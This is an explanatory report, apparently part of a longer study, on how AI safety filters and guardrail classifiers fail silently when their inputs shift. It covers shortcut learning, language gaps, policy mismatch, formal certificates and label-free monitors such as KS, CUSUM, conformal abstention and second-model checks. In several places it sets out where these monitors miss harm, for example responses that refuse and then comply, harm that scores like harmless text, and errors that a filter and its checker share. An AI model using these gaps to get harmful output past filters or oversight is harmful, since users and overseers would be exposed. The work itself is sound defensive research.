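Engineers usually test a filter on examples they set aside before training. They might collect 40,000 labeled texts, train on 80% of them and test on some of the rest. This shows whether the filter can classify texts it wasn't trained on, but only texts from the same collection. If the harmful texts in the collection share some irrelevant feature, those in the test portion share it too, and a filter that relies on that feature gets a high score.

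In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report such a shortcut in a filter built by their own company, Astroware AI. The filter reads a user's prompt and a model's response, and should judge only the response. In its training data, 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so it could do well by judging the prompt alone. They tested this with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, and the filter handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

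The problem was barely visible on ordinary benchmarks, where the filter had an average F1 of 72.8 across six tests. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 100 is perfect. The developers trained the filter further on 106,043 responses designed around its mistakes, including many that turn harmful partway through. They then averaged the weights of the old and new versions, which raised F1 to 83.6.

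The inputs a filter receives can differ from its training data in subject, language or format, and some may come from a model instead of a person. For example, *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that filters built for general conversation are weak on text full of specialist jargon. The company using a filter may also have different rules from the ones its developers trained it on.

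### A self-harm detector leaves its forum

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a self-harm detector at IBM that encountered two of these differences. They built it from 40,000 Reddit posts, counting those from a forum about suicide as self-harm and those from a forum for teenagers as harmless. On posts held back for testing, the detector missed 4.0% of the self-harm posts and flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones.

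IBM wanted to use the detector on prompts and responses about any subject, so Zhang and Ren tested it on 20,000 entries from internal logs of language-model use, keeping only entries that five annotators had all labeled the same way. The rates they report imply that 89 entries concerned self-harm. The detector flagged 106 entries, only 32 of them correctly, and missed the other 57 self-harm entries, or 64%.

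Zhang and Ren say false refusals made the detector almost unusable. Users would have noticed them, because seven in ten flags were wrong. But the false-positive rate was lower on the logs (0.4%) than on the forum posts (1.8%). Most flags were wrong because self-harm was rare in the logs, appearing in only one in 225 entries, compared with about half of the forum posts. If the detector's error rates had been the same on the logs as on the forum posts, it would have caught about 85 of the 89 self-harm entries and raised about 350 false alarms, so an even larger share of its flags would have been wrong.

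The miss rate rose from 4% to 64%, even though overall accuracy rose from 97.2% to 99.3%. A detector that never flagged anything would have been 99.6% accurate. Users had no reason to complain about the misses, which were discovered only because annotators had read the log entries.

The detector also did badly on 6,000 user submissions to an internal platform for improving language models. It missed all of the self-harm material in the background texts, 87.5% of that in the questions and 37.5% of that in the answers. These rates come from very few cases, though, as only eight of the questions concerned self-harm.

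Two of the paper's five experiments appear to test whether machine-written text was part of the problem. Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the forum posts in the test set, and the miss rate rose from 4% to 30%, while the false-positive rate barely changed. They then used an automatic measure to compare the meaning of each post with that of its paraphrase. More than 98% of the pairs scored above 0.8 out of 1, and they concluded that the meaning was the same. That conclusion is a little too strong, because one paraphrase they print scored 0.91 even though it left out the writer's remark about feeling alone. Lost content may therefore explain some of the extra misses.

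Zhang and Ren widened the training data in two more experiments. They ran the original detector on the logs, had people check its flags and collected the false alarms. They then trained one new detector on three classes (self-harm posts, teenagers' posts and these false alarms) and another on only the self-harm posts and the false alarms. The counts in the table were calculated from their reported rates.

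| Detector | Self-harm entries caught, of 89 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 74 |
| Retrained with three classes | 83 | 18 |
| Retrained with two classes | 85 | 28 |

Both remedies worked, and neither made the detector noticeably worse on forum posts. The three-class version also raised fewer false alarms on the background texts from the internal platform. Misses fell surprisingly far given that the only new examples were harmless, and the paper does not explain why.

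The new examples came from the same logs as the test entries, so the improvement may not carry over to other sources. In the last experiment, on two public benchmarks, the retrained detectors had high accuracy but caught few of the self-harm cases and were often wrong when they flagged something. Zhang and Ren attribute this to the benchmarks, which contain few self-harm cases and some wrong labels. They may be right, but that leaves no good evidence of how the detectors would perform in a third setting.

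### From 0.83 to 0.45 in a public contest

PAN, an annual series of contests in text analysis, deliberately changed the data between training and testing in 2026. In one task, teams received a user's query and an AI model's reasoning in response, and had to decide whether the reasoning was safe. The training examples were in one language and had 40 to 56 steps, while those in the final test were in more than 15 languages and averaged five steps.

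Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, reports results for a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. Its F1, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, fell from 0.834 on validation data (examples held back from training) to 0.448 on the final test. Three simpler methods also lost between 0.14 and 0.29.

Condrey writes that the model with the best validation score had the worst test score, but in the paper's own results, two of the simpler methods scored lower on the test. The model with the best validation score still wasn't the best on the test. A method based on word frequencies scored 0.793 in validation and 0.500 on the test, ahead of XLM-RoBERTa.

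Condrey then replaced direct classification of the reasoning with two easier questions. He used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether the query was harmful, and a list of more than 100 phrase patterns in 22 languages to check whether the reasoning contained a refusal. The system called the reasoning unsafe only if the query was harmful and there was no refusal. Neither question depends much on the length of the reasoning, and F1 rose to 0.640. Adding votes from language models, and calling the reasoning unsafe if any of them did, raised F1 to 0.660. That placed third among seven teams, behind a winning score of 0.75.

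The new method can also miss harmful content because it doesn't evaluate what the reasoning says. If a model opens with a refusal and then gives the dangerous instructions anyway, the two-question rule classifies the result as safe. It also passes harmful reasoning that follows an innocent query. Condrey devised the method after seeing the earlier ones fail, so 0.660 probably overstates how well it would handle another change of data.

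Filters have similar difficulties with records of AI agents at work. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) analyzes 1,091 mistakes by PolicyGuard-4B, a filter that checks whether an agent's actions break a written policy. About 90% were missed violations, and the error rate was higher for tasks of more than nine steps. Many of the misses involved small interface details, such as a missing confirmation at the end.

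*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows that a threshold chosen to prevent false alarms can stop doing so when agents get new tasks. Its filter judges agents' replies by their similarity to other text. The researchers set a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. This stricter threshold caught only one of Luna's 19 harmful replies, down from 11. With new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of Luna's 192 harmless replies and 69 of Sol's, so an operator would have given up most of the protection without avoiding false alarms.

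### The same filter in eleven languages

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems on statements that native speakers had written or checked. The harmful ones, about 140 per language, express hatred without slurs, swearing or open insults. The harmless ones look similar. Some, for example, quote hate speech to condemn it. The table gives results for two of the filters in six of the languages.

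| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmful missed | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: harmful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| German | 15.9% | 31.0% | 5.5% | 65.4% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

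Qwen3Guard-8B missed nine times as much harmful content in Hindi as in English. It also flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in any of the other ten languages, so anyone who judged the filter by complaints about wrongful blocking would conclude that it worked best in Hindi.

PolyGuard missed far fewer harmful statements, mainly because it flagged so many statements overall. Its AUROC was 0.87 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, and Qwen3Guard-8B's figures were almost the same. At 0.54, a filter barely distinguishes harmful statements from harmless ones, so changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Individual native speakers who labeled the same Hindi statements had a balanced accuracy of 92% (the average of their accuracy on harmful and on harmless statements).

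A larger model did not help in every language. Going from the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion one raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.84 in English but left it at 0.54 in Hindi. In Arabic, the miss rate rose from 50% to 63%.

The simplest system in the study, a list of offensive words, flagged none of the Hindi statements because the list is in the native script and the statements were in Latin letters. The filter was running and raised no false alarms, but it gave Hindi speakers no protection.

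The exact rates may not apply to chatbots, because Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are designed to judge requests to an AI model and the study used them on hate speech. The Hindi results also combine a change of language with a change of script. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds its own safety systems. These caveats don't easily explain why the same filters did much better in Spanish than in Arabic.

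The gap also appears in conversations between users and AI models. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with questions written by experts in six African countries. Language models wrote a policy and matching conversations for each question, and these were then translated into ten African languages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which applies whatever written policy it receives, had an F1 of 97 when both the policy and the conversation were in English. This fell to 85 when only the conversation was in an African language, and to 78 when both were. The 120-billion-parameter version scored 95, 81 and 52 under the same conditions.

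Keeping the policy in English therefore seems sensible for these two filters, although another, DynaGuard-8B, did better with a translated policy. When everything was translated, error rates, which count both false alarms and misses, ranged from 24% in Swahili to 44% in Nyanja. The Nyanja figure comes from only 39 test entries. The researchers used machine translation and discarded the worst results, but native speakers checked samples in only four languages, so translation mistakes may have caused some of the errors.

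In a small check reported in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Qwen Guard agreed with human judges on all 50 model responses in Korean but on only 35 of 50 in Swahili.

### When the deployer has different rules

Some apparent misses reflect disagreements about what counts as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on Astroware AI's earlier filter, reports that an English benchmark labels requests such as "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. The filter allows these requests, and each one counts as a miss. Astroware calls these labeling errors, but a company running a chatbot for schools might agree with the labels.

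In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how closely existing filters match government rules. They extracted rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines in 13 jurisdictions. For each rule, they had a language model write requests that break it and similar requests that do not. OpenAI's commercial moderation tool, which has fixed categories, caught 1% of the violations and flagged almost none of the permitted requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 30% of the violations and Qwen3Guard-8B caught 44%.

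The moderation tool was working, but some of the rules concern the duties of AI developers, which a general tool for harmful content was never meant to enforce. The fault is in the specification, as it was in Spain's defense plan, which had no response to high voltage. If a company used the tool to comply with these rules, its logs would show almost no violations, and the company might take this as proof that its users were behaving well.

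Filters that read a written policy can do much better. When Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard-20b the relevant rule along with each request, it caught 94% of the violations but also flagged 27% of the permitted requests. In practice, a filter has to find the relevant rule itself. On the main measure of the *SafePyramid* (2026) benchmark, the same filter scored 44.5% when it checked one rule at a time but only 22.5% when it received the whole policy. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, averaged 54.2% with whole policies. Most models did worst on policies with an unfamiliar structure.

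A filter may also keep applying the rules it learned in training instead of the policy it is given. *LPG* (2026) tested for this with texts that broke a policy, deleting only the broken rules from the policy so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a specialized filter, gave that verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, gave it in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. If a company relaxed a rule, DynaGuard might keep enforcing the old one.

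### What a formal certificate proves

A company cannot test a filter on every possible input. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for mathematical guarantees that cover infinitely many inputs at once. They trained three filters for toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Like a probe, each filter calculates a weighted sum of activations, here from its own last layer, and adds a constant. It then converts the result, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

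The activations for a text are a list of numbers, which define a point in space. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic statements through each filter and drew a box around the resulting points, rotated to fit them closely. The lowest score in a box is always at a corner. That corner has the smallest allowed value of every number with a positive weight and the largest allowed value of every number with a negative weight. If the score there is above the threshold, the filter flags every point in the box, and this guarantee is the certificate.

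For example, suppose a filter takes only two numbers as input, with weights of 2 and −1 and no constant. If the box spans 0.5 to 1.5 on the first number and −1 to 0.4 on the second, the lowest sum is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4, or 0.6. This gives a score of 0.65, so a threshold of 0.48 flags everything in the box. If including one more toxic statement extends the box down to 0.1 on the first number, the lowest sum falls to −0.2 and the score to 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the filter passes part of the box as safe.

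All three filters had holes, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the corner of a box with hundreds or thousands of dimensions may be far from the activations of any real text. The researchers answer that some of the original toxic statements also scored well below the threshold, as low as 0.002, which shows that the filters do miss toxic text. But a box drawn around all the statements must have a hole if the filter misses even one of them, so scoring the statements alone would have led to the same conclusion.

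The second method gives a percentage instead of a yes or no. The researchers fitted one or more bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated what percentage of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold. They did this for two thresholds, one with the best balance between misses and false alarms and a lower one that caught every toxic statement in a test set of 100 toxic and 100 harmless statements. The last two columns of the table show the filters' results on that set.

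| Filter | Threshold | Certified coverage | Toxic statements caught | Harmless statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 3% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds were the same. BERT reached full coverage only at a threshold that flagged more than half of the harmless statements. A filter that flagged everything would also have full coverage. GPT-2 had higher coverage than Llama at both thresholds even though it was clearly the worse filter. Llama's size also required a cruder kind of distribution, which makes the percentages hard to compare.

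Even a perfect certificate would cover only part of the harmful text that people might send, because it applies to a region of activations and new harmful text may fall outside that region. Kezins and colleagues tested this with toxic statements that they had not used to draw the boxes. For Llama, only 23% fell inside the single box, so a certificate for that box would not have covered the other 77%. Using several boxes raised the share inside a box to 28% at most.

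The certificate also covers only the final step, from activations to score. If the earlier layers turn a toxic statement in an unfamiliar language into activations that resemble those of harmless text, the filter will pass it even though the final step works as proved. The region was drawn using only toxic statements from one dataset, so the certificates do not cover encouragement of self-harm, for instance.

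## Can silent failure be detected without labelled data?

The weaknesses described in the last section were found because people had labeled the test texts as harmful or harmless. A company that runs a filter on live traffic has the prompts and their scores, but not the correct labels. Labeling millions of prompts would cost too much, and privacy rules may stop staff from reading them.

Suppose a filter flags 2% of prompts and never flags a harmless one. It catches every harmful prompt if they make up 2% of the traffic, but only half of them if they make up 4%. The company sees the same flag rate in both cases.

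Real filters also flag some harmless prompts, so the flag rate depends on three numbers that the company may not know:

flag rate = harmful share × true-positive rate + harmless share × false-positive rate

If the company knows the true-positive and false-positive rates, it can work out the harmful share:

harmful share = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

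*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this kind of correction for language models that grade other models' answers. The correction still works if the share of good answers changes, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

For a filter, that condition holds only if the failure the company is worried about hasn't happened. The filter in the first section's example caught 75% of harmful prompts and flagged 1% of harmless ones. Its flag rate of 1.74% gives a harmful share of 0.74 / 74, or 1%, which is correct. Suppose the harmful share then triples to 3% while the catch rate falls to 25%. The filter flags 1.72% of prompts, and the formula still gives a harmful share of about 1%, but missed harmful prompts have risen from 25 to 225 in every 10,000 prompts.

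*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a probe that judges whether a video model has seen enough to answer a question. On a new benchmark, the probe was 14% accurate at its old threshold and 87% accurate at one chosen using labels from the new data. A label-free correction could not have replaced those labels, because it would have started from the share of positive answers at the old threshold, which no longer worked.

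### Why more unlabeled data does not settle it

The company also has the full text of each prompt, which contains far more information than a flag rate. The extra information helps only if the company can assume something about how the new traffic relates to the old.

A new slang term that starts to appear in prompts might be a joke or a name for a dangerous drug. If the prompts read the same either way, the filter's scores and activations will also be the same, and collecting more unlabelled prompts, however many, won't reveal what the term means.

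In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for classifiers that can return several possible labels. They construct two situations with the same past labelled data and the same new inputs, but different correct labels for some of those inputs. A method without new labels must behave the same way in both. If it is cautious enough to be reliable in both, it is needlessly cautious in one. In the slang example, the filter would have to block the prompts or set them aside even if they were jokes.

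The proof allows the new traffic to differ from the old in any way, but researchers usually assume a narrower range of changes. One common assumption is that the mix of texts changes but any given text keeps its label. Another is that harmful prompts become more or less common but look the same as before. Either assumption can make unlabeled data useful, but the data may not show which one is right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

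The estimated-rate check for model updates avoids this problem because it reruns stored prompts that are known to be harmless, which can't be assumed of new traffic.

### Comparing recent scores with old ones

A company can at least check whether its filter's scores have changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures how much two sets of scores differ. It is the largest gap between the shares of the two sets that fall at or below any given score.

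For example, suppose five reference scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, and the five most recent scores are 0.05, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90.

| Score | Reference scores at or below it | Recent scores at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 0.10 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 0.20 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 0.40 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 0.60 | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
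| 0.90 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The largest gap is 60 percentage points, so the KS statistic is 0.6. With only five scores in each set, a gap this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time, so a monitor has to compare many more scores.

Leong built a monitor that stores the first 100 or 200 scores as a reference. After each new prompt, it uses the KS statistic to compare them with the same number of recent scores. To set the alarm threshold, he ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest KS statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile.

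He then tested the monitor on four filters: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and two smaller classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 texts of a new kind. The five new kinds included reworded harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a form of English spoken in Singapore) and long texts with several parts. With 20 random orderings and two window sizes, this made 800 test cases.

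The monitor passed in 694 of 800 cases, or 86.8%. To pass, it had to raise an alarm after the change and raise none on a matching stream with no change. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 changed streams, so the 106 failures were due to false alarms. In 68 cases the false alarm came before the change, and in 45 it came on the unchanged stream, with seven cases counted in both groups.

With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came about 40 inputs after the change on average, but the delay varied with the filter and the text. For reworded prompts, it averaged 28 inputs with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma. For Singlish, it was 94 inputs with Llama Guard.

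### What the alarm means

Leong cautions that his test measures how well the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The test switched from harmless texts to mostly harmful ones. A perfect filter would give the harmful texts high scores and set off the monitor's alarm. A filter that gave them the same low scores as harmless texts would miss them all without setting off the alarm.

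An alarm may have little to do with harm, as one of the five kinds of text shows. Leong's program cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long texts before the filter read them. The monitor still raised an alarm because the harmless text around the passage looked different from the reference prompts.

The monitor is also poorly suited to traffic with few harmful prompts. If 1% of prompts are harmful, a change in how the filter scores them can move the KS statistic by at most about 0.01. The alarm threshold for DeBERTa in one of Leong's setups was far higher, at 0.292, so the filter's catch rate could fall from 75% to zero without triggering the alarm.

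Leong also simulated a new kind of prompt that made up a small, constant share of traffic. The KS monitor reached 80% detection only when the share was at least 20%. A method called CUSUM reached 80% at a share of 4%, after about 930 inputs, about 37 of them of the new kind. CUSUM adds up how far each score is above its usual level, minus a small allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. Small increases that a 100-score window would miss can therefore add up.

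Ordinary variety in traffic can cause false alarms. Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and computer code, and scored them with DeBERTa. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after he reset the threshold using a representative sample of the mixture. CUSUM raised false alarms almost every time in one run on mixed traffic, but its false-alarm rate barely changed in another. Leong could not explain the difference.

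The 2.6% rate assumes that the company has a representative sample and that the filter was working when the company collected it. If the filter was already missing a certain kind of harm, its low scores for that harm become part of the monitor's baseline.

Even a real change in traffic may do no damage. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticizes existing monitors for raising alarms about such changes, and proposes looking for disagreement between models instead. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses labels to separate harmful shifts from benign ones, a distinction that a company without labels could not make. It counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, because with 1,280 examples a smaller fall could be due to chance. Seven of its shifts were benign by this rule, so an alarm on any of them would have been false.

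Some monitors track signals more closely related to the harm a failure causes. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine five kinds of signal to monitor a filter that detects toxic comments. One compares the overall wording of old and new comments, and another measures how uncertain the filter is. They argue that overall wording may change only modestly while the filter misses more harm. A third signal measures missed harm directly by counting the toxic comments that the filter passed, but in their experiments it used the true labels. For live use, they suggest substitutes such as delayed human reviews or disagreement between models.

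### Letting the filter decline to decide

A filter can decline to judge a text when it has too little basis for a decision, instead of just raising an alarm. Conformal abstention uses labeled examples to work out how confident the filter has to be before it judges a text.

For each labeled example, the method calculates an error by subtracting the probability the filter assigned to the correct label from 1. If the filter gives a harmful prompt a 0.9 probability of being harmful, the error is 0.1. Suppose there are 99 examples and the company wants the correct label to be included 90% of the time. The method then uses the 90th smallest error, say 0.3, as its limit.

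When a new prompt arrives, the method keeps every label whose error would be 0.3 or less:

- At a score of 0.9, "harmful" would have an error of 0.1 and "harmless" 0.9. Only "harmful" stays, so the filter blocks the prompt.
- At a score of 0.5, both labels would have an error of 0.5. Neither stays, so the filter abstains and passes the prompt to a person or another system.

With a limit of 0.6, both labels would stay at a score of 0.5, and the filter would abstain for that reason instead.

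Coverage is the share of prompts whose correct label stays in the set. The 90% guarantee holds if the new prompts are like the labeled examples, but it can fail badly otherwise. In Leong's tests with reworded prompts, coverage fell from about 90% to between 17.5% and 39.5%, depending on the filter. Rewording explains only part of this drop, because his labeled examples were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful.

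The usual remedy is to give more weight to the labeled examples that most resemble the new traffic. Leong trained a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones by their activations. If the classifier rated an old example four times as typical of the new traffic as of the old, Leong gave that example a weight of 4. He kept all weights between 0.1 and 10 so that no single example could dominate.

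This step failed without any warning for three of the four filters. Their activations contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt, and there were only 300 labeled examples. With so many numbers, a simple classifier can separate almost any two small groups perfectly. It therefore scored every old example as completely unlike the new traffic and gave each one the minimum weight of 0.1, which had the same effect as using no weights. For reworded prompts, the remedy added at most 1.5 percentage points of coverage for these three filters, while it raised DeBERTa's coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%.

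Leong checked this explanation by splitting one set of prompts at random into "old" and "new" groups. Using Text-Moderation's activations, the classifier told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had trained on, but did no better than chance on other prompts. Much of the apparent difference between old and new traffic can therefore be due to having too few examples.

Principal component analysis, a standard method, can compress the activations to a few numbers that keep most of their variation. Leong compressed them to 32 numbers and tested the result on prompts from public collections. Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%. ShieldGemma's weights became equal again with 64 numbers, and Llama Guard's with 128.

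These gains are less reliable than they look. Leong measured them on only this one kind of change, and ShieldGemma had already reached about 76.5% coverage with the failed weights, at least partly through a side effect of the formula. More importantly, he did not measure how often the filters abstained. A set that contains both labels always includes the correct one, so a filter that always abstained could have 100% coverage.

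### Predicting the filter's mistakes

Another approach is to train a second model to predict, from a prompt and the filter's verdict, whether the verdict is correct. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) describes a method for this, developed at Microsoft for services whose staff may not read users' prompts. The second model learns from labelled examples collected elsewhere.

The experiment used 13 public datasets and held out one at a time to imitate unfamiliar traffic. The second model learned from the other 12 and then judged the filter's decisions on the one held out. The strongest version used GPT-5.4 with ten labeled examples in its instructions. The table shows the best GPT-5.4 setup for each filter.

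| Filter | Filter's accuracy | GPT-5.4's accuracy in judging it | Datasets with a gain, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 11 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68% | 78.9% | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 82.7% | 9 |

The comparison makes sense because a model that always trusted the filter would be right as often as the filter. The gains of 11 to 26 percentage points are large, but they are averages. When Qwen3Guard was the filter, GPT-5.4 did better than always trusting it on fewer than half of the datasets. Smaller models gained less, and a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters did slightly worse than always trusting Qwen3Guard or GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

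A filter gives only two possible verdicts, so predicting that it is wrong amounts to giving the opposite verdict. GPT-5.4 was therefore acting as a second, more accurate filter. Some of its advantage may also come from having information about what to detect. Five of the datasets consist of hidden instructions in documents or tool outputs, or of attempts to extract information, which a general filter for harmful content may not classify as harmful.

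Faulkner and colleagues advise against estimating a filter's accuracy by averaging the second model's confidence. Even the best of the models that gave probabilities was off by about 21 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.4 gave no probabilities.

The probabilities were more useful for ranking. If a company accepted only the decisions in which the best-ranking model had the most confidence, it could keep 24% to 36% of all decisions with an error rate of no more than 10%, and send the rest to a stronger filter. But Faulkner and colleagues used labels to find these cutoffs, so a company would have to assume that they also work for its own traffic.

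*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) applies probes to the filter's own activations. One probe looks for harmful texts among those the filter passed, and another looks for harmless texts among those it blocked. If a probe estimates that a decision is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it. Separate probes did better than a single shared one in all 60 comparisons.

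The probes were tested with three filters on two datasets, using GPT-5-Nano's judgments as the correct answers. They caught 29% to 81% of the harmful texts that the filters had missed. Llama Guard 3's overall accuracy on one dataset rose from 86.4% to 92.6%, but the share of harmless texts blocked also rose, from 4.9% to 8.0%.

On the same dataset, probes given only the filter's score caught 22% of Llama Guard's misses, compared with 70% for probes given its activations. The filter had rated many of these harmful texts safe with high confidence, so its scores were little help in finding the mistakes. This is another reason to doubt that monitoring scores alone would detect missed harm.

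The probes also learned GPT-5-Nano's mistakes. When Sandoval and Topcu checked the results against human labels, accuracy rose in four of the six combinations but fell in two. In one of those two, the accuracy of a filter called WildGuard fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. WildGuard had trained on some of the same data, which made it unusually hard to improve.

The same probes can be used to monitor traffic for changes. If their probabilities are accurate, the average estimated chance of error equals the filter's error rate. If the filter passes 1,000 texts and the average estimate is 3%, about 30 of them should be harmful. The monitor raises an alarm when the number of verdicts the probes flag as possibly wrong stays above its usual level.

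Sandoval and Topcu tested this by gradually adding one of ten categories of harm that the probes had not been trained on. The new category's share of traffic rose from zero to 30% over 19,000 texts. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share reached 11.5%. By then, about 420 texts from the new category had arrived, and the filter had wrongly passed roughly 40 to 170 harmful ones, depending on the category.

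A KS monitor on ordinary scores also detected all 100 changes. It reacted slightly later, at a share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms in 90 runs without a change, while the probes raised 14. A third monitor, which counted low-confidence verdicts, raised false alarms in all 90 because the share of such verdicts had drifted from 6.1% to 7.3%. The trained probes were not clearly better than the simple KS monitor for detection alone. Their main advantage is that they can also correct the filter's verdicts.

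### Can the second model fail at the same time?

A second model can fail under the same shift as the filter, because it also learned from old examples. Sandoval and Topcu's formula for the error rate holds only while the probes' probabilities are accurate for current traffic, and they acknowledge that a shift can make those probabilities inaccurate. Suppose a new kind of harmful text produces activations that resemble those of harmless text. The filter passes it, and a probe reading the same activations may also miss it. The estimated error rate could then stay at 3% while the true rate rose.

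Their own experiments include two cases in which the monitor raised no alarm for a new category of harm. In five longer tests, they added new categories one at a time. After each alarm, they repaired the probes using newly labeled texts and reset the monitor to treat the current mixture as normal. The monitor missed fraud when it arrived fifth in one test and material harm when it arrived fourth in another, although it had detected both in every run when they arrived first. By the time of these misses, earlier categories made up 54% of the traffic it treated as normal in one test and 43% in the other.

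Sandoval and Topcu point out that nobody labels any texts unless the monitor raises an alarm, so they could not confirm whether its silence was harmless. The filter might have handled the new categories well enough. But if a company keeps resetting its monitor after each problem, the alarm threshold can gradually rise until even a high level of trouble doesn't trigger it.

A separate model such as GPT-5.4 reads the text itself, so it does not depend on the filter's activations, but it may still make the same mistakes as the filter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to the summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). *Great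 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

To see why this matters, suppose that a filter and a second model each miss 25% of harmful prompts. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 6.25%. If the second model misses 60% of the prompts that the filter misses, both miss 15%. (The 60% here is only an illustration. The leaderboard figure concerns which wrong answer two models choose, not how often one fails when the other does.)

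Choosing a model from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. This differs from the 2025 finding about developers, perhaps because the earlier work mostly used multiple-choice questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models and specialized grading models also tended to be wrong on the same cases, so passing difficult cases from one kind to the other brought only small gains.

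None of these four studies of shared mistakes tested safety filters on changing traffic. CorrectGuard comes closer, because its second models checked filters on unseen datasets. The second models corrected many of the filters' mistakes, so a filter and its second model do not always fail together. But Faulkner and colleagues also found failures that several of their second models shared, and conclude that the method is not a universally reliable monitor.

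### What each method would miss

A company could combine several of these methods, since they depend on different assumptions.

| Method | What it assumes | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the flag rate | The filter's error rates have not changed | A fall in the share of harmful prompts caught |
| KS monitor | Trouble noticeably changes the distribution of scores | Harmful prompts that are rare or score like harmless ones |
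| Reweighted conformal abstention | A text keeps its old label, and some old examples resemble the new traffic | Harmless-looking prompts whose meaning has changed |
| CorrectGuard | Labeled examples from elsewhere teach a second model to recognize the filter's mistakes | Mistakes that both models make |
| Regime-Conditional Verification | The probes' probabilities stay accurate as traffic changes | Harm with familiar activations, or harm the monitor already treats as normal |

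All five methods together can still miss the slang term if the filter gives prompts containing it low scores, their activations look ordinary and the second model also fails to recognise it. Someone who knows what the term means has to read some of the prompts that the filter passed.

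## How much testing reveals a failed safeguard?

A person can check an AI filter by reading what it let through, but an idle relay produces no output to check. To find out whether the relay still works, technicians have to feed it a simulated fault and see whether it trips, which engineers in industrial safety call a proof test. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a simple formula for how much protection is lost between tests.

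### Dead for half the interval

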